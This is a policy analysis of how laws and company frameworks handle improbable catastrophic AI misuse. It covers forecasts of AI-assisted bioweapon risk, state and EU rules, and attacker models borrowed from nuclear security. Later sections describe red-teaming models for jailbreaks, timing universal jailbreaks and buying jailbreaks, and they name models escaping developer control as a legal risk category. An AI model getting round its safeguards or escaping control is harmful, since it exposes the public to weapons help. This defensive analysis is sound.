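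The institute surveyed a second panel after August 2025, when o3's result was already public, and that panel's median was again 0.3%, so 1.5% shouldn't be taken as the current risk. The comparison isn't exact, because the panels had different members and the second question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, but it suggests that a high test score alarmed people less once it had happened than when they imagined it.

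The 77 members of the second panel also predicted the results of Active Site's trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish, but only 5% did. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After learning the result, the panel lowered its median estimate of the probability of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. Its members said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI increased novices' success from 5% to 25%.

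These forecasts are more useful than a single guess because they show how people respond to evidence, but they are weak estimates of probability. In the second panel's first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The panel's definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, so the figure is not the probability of an attack alone.

The forecast about safeguards also has a practical weakness, because it assumes that developers keep the leading models' weights private, that their protections resist users' attempts to bypass them, and that major economies require screening of DNA orders. RAND found that open-weight models are comparable to the leading ones and that their safeguards are easy to remove, so a regulator can't yet count on the drop to 0.4%.

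### Two ways to model the risk

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn such evidence into numbers that regulators could use. For each kind of attack, they calculate the yearly harm with AI and subtract the baseline, which is the harm that would happen anyway:

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI).

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. These closely match threat, vulnerability and consequence in the DHS formula. The subtraction makes the result a marginal risk, so regulators don't blame AI for crimes people already commit without it.

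One estimate is that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide losses from cyberattacks. The baseline is $500 billion a year, taken from an estimate that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $68 billion figure depends heavily on its own assumptions about how AI changes each kind of crime, and it leaves out what AI does for defenders. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing. If defenders used AI to cancel out all of that, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year therefore doesn't depend on the exact figures, but it does depend on AI not helping defenders equally against skilled intruders.

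They give no number for biological attacks. An attack requires several steps in a row, so P, the chance that it succeeds, is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker without AI has an 80% chance of planning an attack correctly and a one in 1,000 chance of completing all the physical steps. Perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance only from 0.0008 to 0.001, while AI that made the physical steps ten times as likely to succeed would raise it to 0.008. The sceptics' argument about skill and materials relies on this reasoning, but it holds only if planning is fairly easy without AI. If the chance of planning correctly were only 8%, perfect advice would multiply the overall chance by more than 12.

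Researchers can't estimate these figures from past attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero in the modern record, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Existing tests mostly cover planning and design, where the models already do well. No single test is hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack. Experts could estimate each step, but nobody could check their answers against real attacks. Anterola and colleagues also warn that automated laboratories and biological design software are weakening the physical barriers, so any reassurance from those barriers may be temporary.

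*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that analysts may not have imagined the most important catastrophes. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate each one's probability and cost, with the process repeated regularly. Keeping the teams apart should stop the people who write a vivid scenario from also deciding how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues expect this to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency.

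The proposal is modeled on an existing US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary dirty bomb in Atlanta. The insurers must assume that the bomb has gone off, so they estimate only the damage. If underwriters had to estimate the probability of an AI-enabled attack, they would have no more data than the experts who advised DHS. The proposal is therefore better for finding scenarios and estimating their costs than for estimating how likely they are. A regulator could use it to list possible attacks, and then use Anterola and colleagues' subtraction to work out what AI adds to each.

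### Which sense of "speculative" still applies?

AI-enabled cyberattacks are already happening, so they are neither unproven nor improbable. But the chance of a catastrophe is still hard to quantify. Recent US AI laws and bills roughly define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The estimated $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from many small crimes, so it doesn't show how likely AI is to cause a single catastrophic incident.

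No public trial or case shows AI enabling an untrained person to make and release a dangerous pathogen. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. But models have passed tests of several of the necessary skills, and the main laboratory evidence that AI does not greatly help people with such work comes from models that developers have since replaced several times.

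Biological misuse best fits the sense "impossible to quantify", especially the part of the risk that AI adds. The forecasts support "thought improbable" only for a single year. If the yearly chance stayed at 0.2% to 0.3%, the chance over 20 years would be between 4% and 6%, though these figures include accidents and attacks without AI.

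## What do AI laws and company policies require against improbable misuse?

Nobody can say how likely someone is to use AI to make a biological weapon, so a law that covered only likely attacks might never cover this one. American state laws avoid this problem by covering "foreseeable and material" risks, with no minimum probability. But they mainly require large AI companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, so the companies decide how much to protect against improbable attacks. Federal proposals would let the government stop a model if the risk is "imminent" or "near-term", but it is unclear whether an attack that nobody has attempted could qualify.

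To see the differences, suppose a large American company's tests suggest, but don't prove, that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody is known to have tried.

### California's "foreseeable and material risk"

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of catastrophe.

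SB 53 uses the definition of catastrophic risk given earlier, a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the model must also contribute materially to the harm and do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
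- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". An event can be foreseeable without being likely, as the September 11 lawsuits showed. "Material" is harder to interpret. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. Under that test, a one in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths would probably be material, since it amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. But a court would still need an estimate of the probability, and it might interpret "material" differently in a safety law.

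If a criminal directs a model through each step of a break-in, the attack appears to fall outside the definition's item on cyberattacks, however much damage it does, because the criminal is providing human oversight. The law therefore covers biological misuse, which is poorly documented, more clearly than the human-directed hacking that companies already report.

The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This is a simple version of marginal risk. It protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but gives less protection if the model works out why a particular user's experiment failed, because no publication contains that answer. A company also can't defend its model by showing that a competitor's model of the same kind provides the same information.

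The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards and protects its models from theft. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must normally also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

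The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards a company must use. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this a "very light-touch approach". To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

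Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the law. The objection is especially strong for improbable misuse, because a company could neglect its promised safeguards for years without causing visible harm that would prompt an investigation. The law protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation. In the novice case, an employee would find it easier to show that the company had broken its own framework than that the danger was specific and substantial.

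Officials also won't learn from incident reports about the failed attempts that could show whether an attack was becoming more likely. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But misuse generally counts only once it has caused catastrophic harm, and the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a terrorist tried to get a model's help and failed, the company would not have to tell the state.

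### New York's clause on "an intervening human actor"

New York passed a clause on harm done by people other than the developer, then removed it. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

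Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this standard as narrower than California's. The word "probable" would have mattered most, because a developer could have argued that an attack everyone considers improbable cannot be a probable consequence of releasing a model, and so falls outside the law even if it would kill thousands.

The original act was also stricter in that it banned developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the replacement in March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier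 AI Models*, 2026).

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops both the clause on human actors and the ban on release. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The law now covers improbable attacks more easily, but it requires less of the developer in those cases.

The penalties are for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, or for making misleading statements, not for causing harm, so developers may still argue that another person was responsible for any harm, but this will rarely help them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours and lets a new office in its financial regulator write rules. That office could ask for more detail than California does about how companies assess misuse.

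### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition as the California and New York laws. Its framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. The version the state Senate passed has the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

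The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company must provide unredacted documents. The audit partly answers the objection that nobody checks compliance. But the auditor reports on whether the company has met the law's requirements, not on whether its safety plan is good enough, so a company that follows a weak plan can pass.

### When a company "cannot rule out" the risk

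The state laws let companies set their own capability thresholds, so company policies largely determine what happens in the novice case. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger safeguards. The company describes a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and adds the safeguards if the model has it. Like the FDA's exploitability ratings, this method doesn't require anyone to estimate how often people will attack.

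Anthropic faced something close to the novice case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it applied the protections because it could no longer clearly rule this out. They included automatic filters to block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level of protections.

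OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the High rating as a precaution.

Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. A laboratory trial that summer found that the models of the time gave novices no large benefit, so the companies may have overestimated the danger. Their decisions were still reasonable on the evidence they had. A company can loosen a filter that proves unnecessary, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already read. However, the filters also block some legitimate research.

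This approach becomes less useful once models are so capable that the company can't use the tests to rule out the danger for any new model. The threshold then no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest. The rule also doesn't specify how strong the safeguards should be.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also sets criteria for which dangers to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either sudden or irreversible. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a path by which AI could lead to the harm, so a lack of past attacks doesn't exclude a scenario. However, a scenario could fail the "measurable" criterion if nobody has designed a test for the ability involved.

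Companies can also weaken their policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 makes it harder for companies to break their commitments secretly, but it allows them to weaken those commitments if they publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days.

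### How the EU chooses scenarios

The European Union gives companies less freedom over which dangers to consider. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, which includes reasonably foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

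The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories follow a structured process to identify risks, then develop scenarios for each one, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must cover four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. A signatory therefore can't leave out biological weapons on the grounds that an attack is improbable. But it chooses the detailed scenarios, so it could still miss an important one.

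The next step signatories commit to is estimating how likely and how severe each risk is, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They may give the estimate in words instead of numbers, which avoids false precision but makes the estimate harder to check. A company could call an attack "very unlikely" without saying whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

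The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using measurable risk tiers that it must set in advance. The tiers must be based at least partly on what the model can do, and the company must leave a safety margin for error. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The company must also justify its criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them, whereas California has no equivalent review.

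The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company can skip them if it shows its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The first exemption relies on comparing the models' abilities, including their scores on standard tests, so it is only as reliable as those comparisons.

### What "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July. As far as public records show, it was still a bill in early December. It would apply to misuse through regular assessments and emergency orders.

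Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with two important changes. It adds help with a "cyber weapon", which would cover some of the human-directed hacking that the state laws leave out. It also requires that help with a weapon be "not publicly available" rather than "expert-level". It is unclear whether help from other AI models counts as publicly available. A developer might argue that its model adds nothing if people can get the same help from a model they can download free.

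Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

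This brings back the number that capability thresholds avoid. If the only risk is one kind of attack, the test is a form of break-even analysis:

highest acceptable yearly chance of attack = yearly benefit ÷ loss from an attack.

Suppose a model brings $5 billion a year in benefits (the figures here are invented). If an attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the model passes a cost-benefit test when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 200 a year. For a loss of $100 trillion, the chance must be below 1 in 20,000. Nobody has the evidence to tell whether a biological risk is above or below such a threshold.

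The test compares totals, like Posner's method for judging spending on catastrophes. A very useful model could therefore pass even if a cheap filter would remove half of its remaining risk.

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk, a "present" one could be a risk of that kind that exists now. On that reading, the Secretary could act in the novice case as soon as the model could give the help, before anybody tried to use it. But "imminent" ordinarily describes something about to happen, and a court might require signs that an attack was near. Congress could settle the question by stating whether the danger or the harm must be imminent.

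The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning the company if there was no time. The company could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Until the order became final, the company could go to court only on constitutional claims. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

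The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on these subjects, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As drafted, the ban would take effect immediately, while companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, so the public could lose California's protections before the federal ones began.

### Anthropic's draft and the President's objections

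Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. Developers would have to test for serious risks and publish safety plans, and registered outside evaluators would review them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale set in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, which seems to leave out chemical weapons.

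The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. This protects companies better than the FRONTIER Act does against an official who acts on a weak suspicion, but it may take longer. It would also be harder to use in the novice case, because the department would need to persuade a judge that a risk was near-term when its main evidence was an inconclusive test. Anthropic would have to obey the law it is proposing, so it has an interest in a demanding standard, though that doesn't show the standard is wrong.

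Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no losses above $1 billion. That record is weak evidence about a new model with abilities that earlier ones lacked.

President Trump objects to state AI regulation in general. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and hold back American companies in global competition. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the three laws remain in place. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the Illinois law is broader and more burdensome than what the administration appears to want from states.

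The President is partly right about conflicting rules, since the states have different reporting deadlines and only Illinois requires audits. But the three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and their heaviest duties spare start-ups by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His objections about cost and uniformity are no reason to think that catastrophic misuse is too improbable to regulate. A single federal law could meet them and still cover such misuse.

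### Who would have to act in the novice case?

Under every text, the company would do most of the work on the model that might help a novice, and the government would do little before release.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company follows its own framework and publishes a summary of its assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with any further rules from the new state office |
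| Illinois's law | Framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 | The same as California, plus a yearly check by an outside auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code | Act's duties apply; Code is voluntary | A signatory writes scenarios, estimates the risk, reports to the AI Office, and holds the model back if the risk is unacceptable |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | For the largest companies, a licensed organisation weighs benefits against risk; the Commerce Secretary may suspend the model if the risk is "imminent" |
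| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | The company tests and reports; the Commerce Department must convince a judge before anyone can block the model |

None of the American laws in the table would require the company to add a filter unless its own framework did. If the framework followed Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 approach, the company would have to add safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. If the framework required safeguards only after tests proved that the model helps novices, the company could release the model without them and still comply with SB 53, as long as it described its approach honestly.

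The timing of government action matters most for open-weight models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It could not remove copies held by anyone else. A government that waits for signs of an attack can still switch off a model that runs on the company's own machines, but for an open-weight model the last effective control is what the company decides before release.

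## Which approaches from older technologies suit catastrophic misuse of AI?

Regulators of reactors, pathogens, chemicals and medical devices have ways to require protection without knowing how likely an attack is. Four of these could apply to AI. Exploitability ratings suit AI best, because testers can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, and measure it again when the model changes. Control of materials is the most dependable barrier to a biological attack, but it can't stop hacking. A design basis threat would specify which attackers a company has to stop. Break-even analysis is useful mainly for cheap safeguards.

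All of these approaches except control of materials work much less well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

### How AI differs from older hazards

Critics of borrowing from older technologies mostly focus on nuclear controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that international controls on nuclear weapons work because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, and developers keep learning to do more with less computing power.

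This is a good argument against an international agency meant to keep some countries from getting AI. It is weaker against the NRC's method of deciding which attackers a company must stop, because that method would work just as well if uranium were common. The commentary itself recommends learning from the FDA and the UN's civil aviation agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Many use that history to describe a problem precisely or to learn what would fail, and neither use requires AI to be like nuclear technology.

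For domestic rules, the most important difference is that people can copy an AI model. Guards can retake a reactor because it stays where it is, but nobody can recall model weights that have spread. According to RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time had already spread by 2024.

One model also serves many purposes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that rules for a whole model are bound to be shallow. A tool for writing children's stories and a tool for screening loans may run on the same model, and they share only technical properties such as size, which are a poor guide to the danger. Wang and colleagues would normally regulate uses instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a different proposal, to regulate large AI developers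 as companies rather than regulate their models or how people use them.

Wang and colleagues accept rules for the technology itself if three conditions hold: other rules would be impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology; and the benefits of the rules exceed their costs. Biological misuse meets the first condition, since punishing someone after an epidemic is too late. Whether it meets the others depends on how much AI adds to the danger and what the safeguards cost.

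AI abilities also change within months, while the NRC once went nine years between major changes to its design basis threat. An AI regulator that updated its threat description that slowly would be describing attackers who used models several generations old.

Finally, an intruder at a reactor has to cross a fence, but someone misusing a chatbot doesn't have to enter the developer's site. They look like any other customer and do the damage elsewhere, perhaps months later. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* pointed out in 2023 that whether a request is harmful may depend on facts the company can't see. But a company that runs the model on its own machines has one advantage over a reactor's guards, because it can read the requests, close an account, and strengthen the safeguards for every user at once.

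### A design basis threat for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing a design basis threat for AI. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a limit set in advance. The attacker it considers is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

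A regulator could build on this and require companies to stop an attacker with

- **skill:** basic scientific or technical training, but no experience with dangerous pathogens or other weapons;
- **money:** up to $30,000;
- **time:** up to a year;
- **access:** ordinary paid accounts with several AI companies, new accounts after a ban, and any way round the safeguards that is circulating online.

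The year is longer than the eight weeks novices had in Active Site's laboratory trial, because a real attacker could keep trying. The access is broad because people refused by one company can go to another.

Such a rule would suit AI because, like the nuclear rule, it would not require an estimate of how many people will attack. It would tell companies how much protection is enough, which California's law leaves them to decide. It would also set the same minimum for every company, so careful companies would not lose customers to careless ones.

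The approach used to protect nuclear reactors fits AI misuse less well in some ways. A reactor has a limited amount of equipment that matters, so its operator can list the combinations of equipment that guards must protect, but nobody can list every harmful task a general-purpose model might help with. An attacker could also split a plan among different companies' models, so that no company would see the whole plan.

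The sketch leaves out experts too, such as a disgruntled virologist. A filter strict enough to stop that virologist would also block most legitimate virology. The select-agent rules, which check the people who handle dangerous pathogens, are a better model for experts. An AI company could reserve advanced biological help for researchers whose identity and employer it has verified. The researchers' laboratory would then share responsibility for its own staff.

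### RAND's five levels of attacker

Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid the safeguards altogether. RAND's 2024 report is about this danger. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five levels, each with a matching level of security. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same five:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
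|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
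| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

This is much like a set of design basis threats, with the skill, money, time and access spelled out. But the levels measure the ability to break into computers, so they don't carry over to misuse. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has three times the budget of a level 2 attacker and may not know how to hack. A virologist with no hacking skills would rank at the bottom of RAND's scale, yet could be a chatbot's most dangerous user. A regulator would therefore need one description for people who might steal a model and another for users who might misuse it.

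For theft, companies could reasonably be responsible for stopping attackers up to level 3, with the government sharing responsibility above that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to guard than weights because people carry it in their heads. They concluded that a company could probably reach level 3 security while still looking like an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and some of the measures might be impossible without the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level.

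American nuclear law leaves defense against enemy states to the armed forces, but AI companies could not safely do the same. Soldiers who arrive late at a reactor can still recapture it and limit the damage, but police can't recover the copies once a model's weights have been stolen. States also attack in peacetime. Under RAND's definition, the leading countries can carry out level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. A thief needs little beyond the weights, because running a model costs far less than training one. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running one at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

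A company therefore has to hold off even a state long enough for someone to notice the attack and respond, and a named agency has to be ready to respond. Apollo Research (2025) proposed that governments build this ability through an incident system that can track threats from AI and contain them quickly, modelled partly on the systems for nuclear power and aviation. California's incident reports would not be enough for such a system, because companies don't have to report most failed attempts.

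### Who should play the attacker?

The value of a design basis threat depends on how well defences are tested against it. In AI, the equivalent of a force-on-force exercise is red teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from a protected model. Clymer and colleagues would let employees, contractors or outside users do this, provided the testers are on average more competent than the novices they represent, have at least as many resources, and have a strong incentive to succeed. The testers would keep working after release, watching social media and black markets for new ways round the safeguards.

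Incentives are the hardest part of self-testing to get right. An AI company, like a nuclear plant operator running its own mock attack, has little reason to help the attackers win, since a failed test could delay a valuable product. But its staff know the safeguards best, and outside testers without that knowledge may miss weaknesses.

It would probably be best for a government body to choose the attacker, run the final test and announce whether the model passed, while the company supplies access and technical help. The UK's AI Security Institute already has much of the necessary skill. Its testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Publishing a pass or fail would matter as much as it did for nuclear plants. Any successful attack method should stay secret until the company has fixed the weakness, because anyone who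 reads about it could use it the same day.

### How much effort dangerous help takes

The FDA asks device makers how easily someone could exploit a weakness, without asking how many people will try. The equivalent question for AI is how much time, money and skill a person needs to get dangerous help from a model.

Clymer and colleagues show how to measure how much help a person can get from a protected model for a given amount of effort. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps of an attack. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got answered after each hour of work. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model would give. It also adds the time a real user would lose when the developer closed their account. It then plots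 the help obtained against the total time as a curve.

The shape of that curve depends heavily on whether testers find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for almost any request. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and each takes three hours to extract, for a total of 150 hours. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak in ten hours, they can get all 50 answers soon afterwards.

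Some models have become harder to jailbreak. AISI's expert testers needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement, reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours. That is a large improvement, but several hours is not long for an attacker who has a year. A novice would need longer than the expert testers, though nobody has published a figure.

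Protection also differs between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among leading models, so attackers could choose a model with weaker safeguards. If several models can give equally dangerous help, the public is only as safe as the least protected model allows. By contrast, a patient with a secure insulin pump is no worse off because another company sells an insecure one. AI therefore needs a common minimum standard of protection more than medical devices do.

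A rating of this kind can go out of date overnight, because a jailbreak that took weeks to discover may take only minutes to copy once it is published. The rating should therefore reflect how quickly the company finds and fixes weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. It also has to forecast the risk a month ahead and act before the risk passes the limit. Repeating tests every year, as the FDA suggests, would be far too slow.

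The rating must also reflect how good the model's help is. A poorly protected model with little knowledge of viruses may be less dangerous than a well-protected one that can correct an expert's mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues then go further than the FDA and use the curve to calculate risk. This means estimating how many people would try and how long each would persist. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack and could do nothing without the model. Ninety give up after a month, by which time each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The other ten continue for six months and have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is

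(90 × 0.001) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.19 a year.

Suppose getting round the safeguards takes one month. The 90 give up before they receive any help. The other ten have five months left, which might give each a 0.8% chance, so the expected number falls to 0.08. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how safeguards do much more to stop people who give up easily than people who persist.

The calculation requires knowing how many people will attempt an attack, which nobody knows. A regulator can stop before that step and require that the attacker described in the design basis threat could not get the AI's help within the stated time and budget. The two methods work well together because the design basis threat defines the attacker, and the other method shows whether the safeguards would stop them.

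### What $1 billion of safeguards must achieve

Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion a year and the catastrophe they guard against would cause a loss of $1 trillion. To break even, they must reduce its yearly probability by

$1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. That is one catastrophe prevented every 1,000 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys included a question about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, so the event roughly matches the example. The table shows what share of the yearly risk the safeguards would have to remove under different estimates.

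| Yearly probability | Where the estimate comes from | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Lower end of the middle half of the second panel's first answers | More than all of it |
| 0.2% | Second panel's median, after the trial with novices | 50% |
| 0.7% | The same panel, if a later trial showed a large benefit from AI | 14% |
| 1% | Upper end of the middle half of the second panel's first answers | 10% |
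| 1.25% | First panel's median, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 8% |

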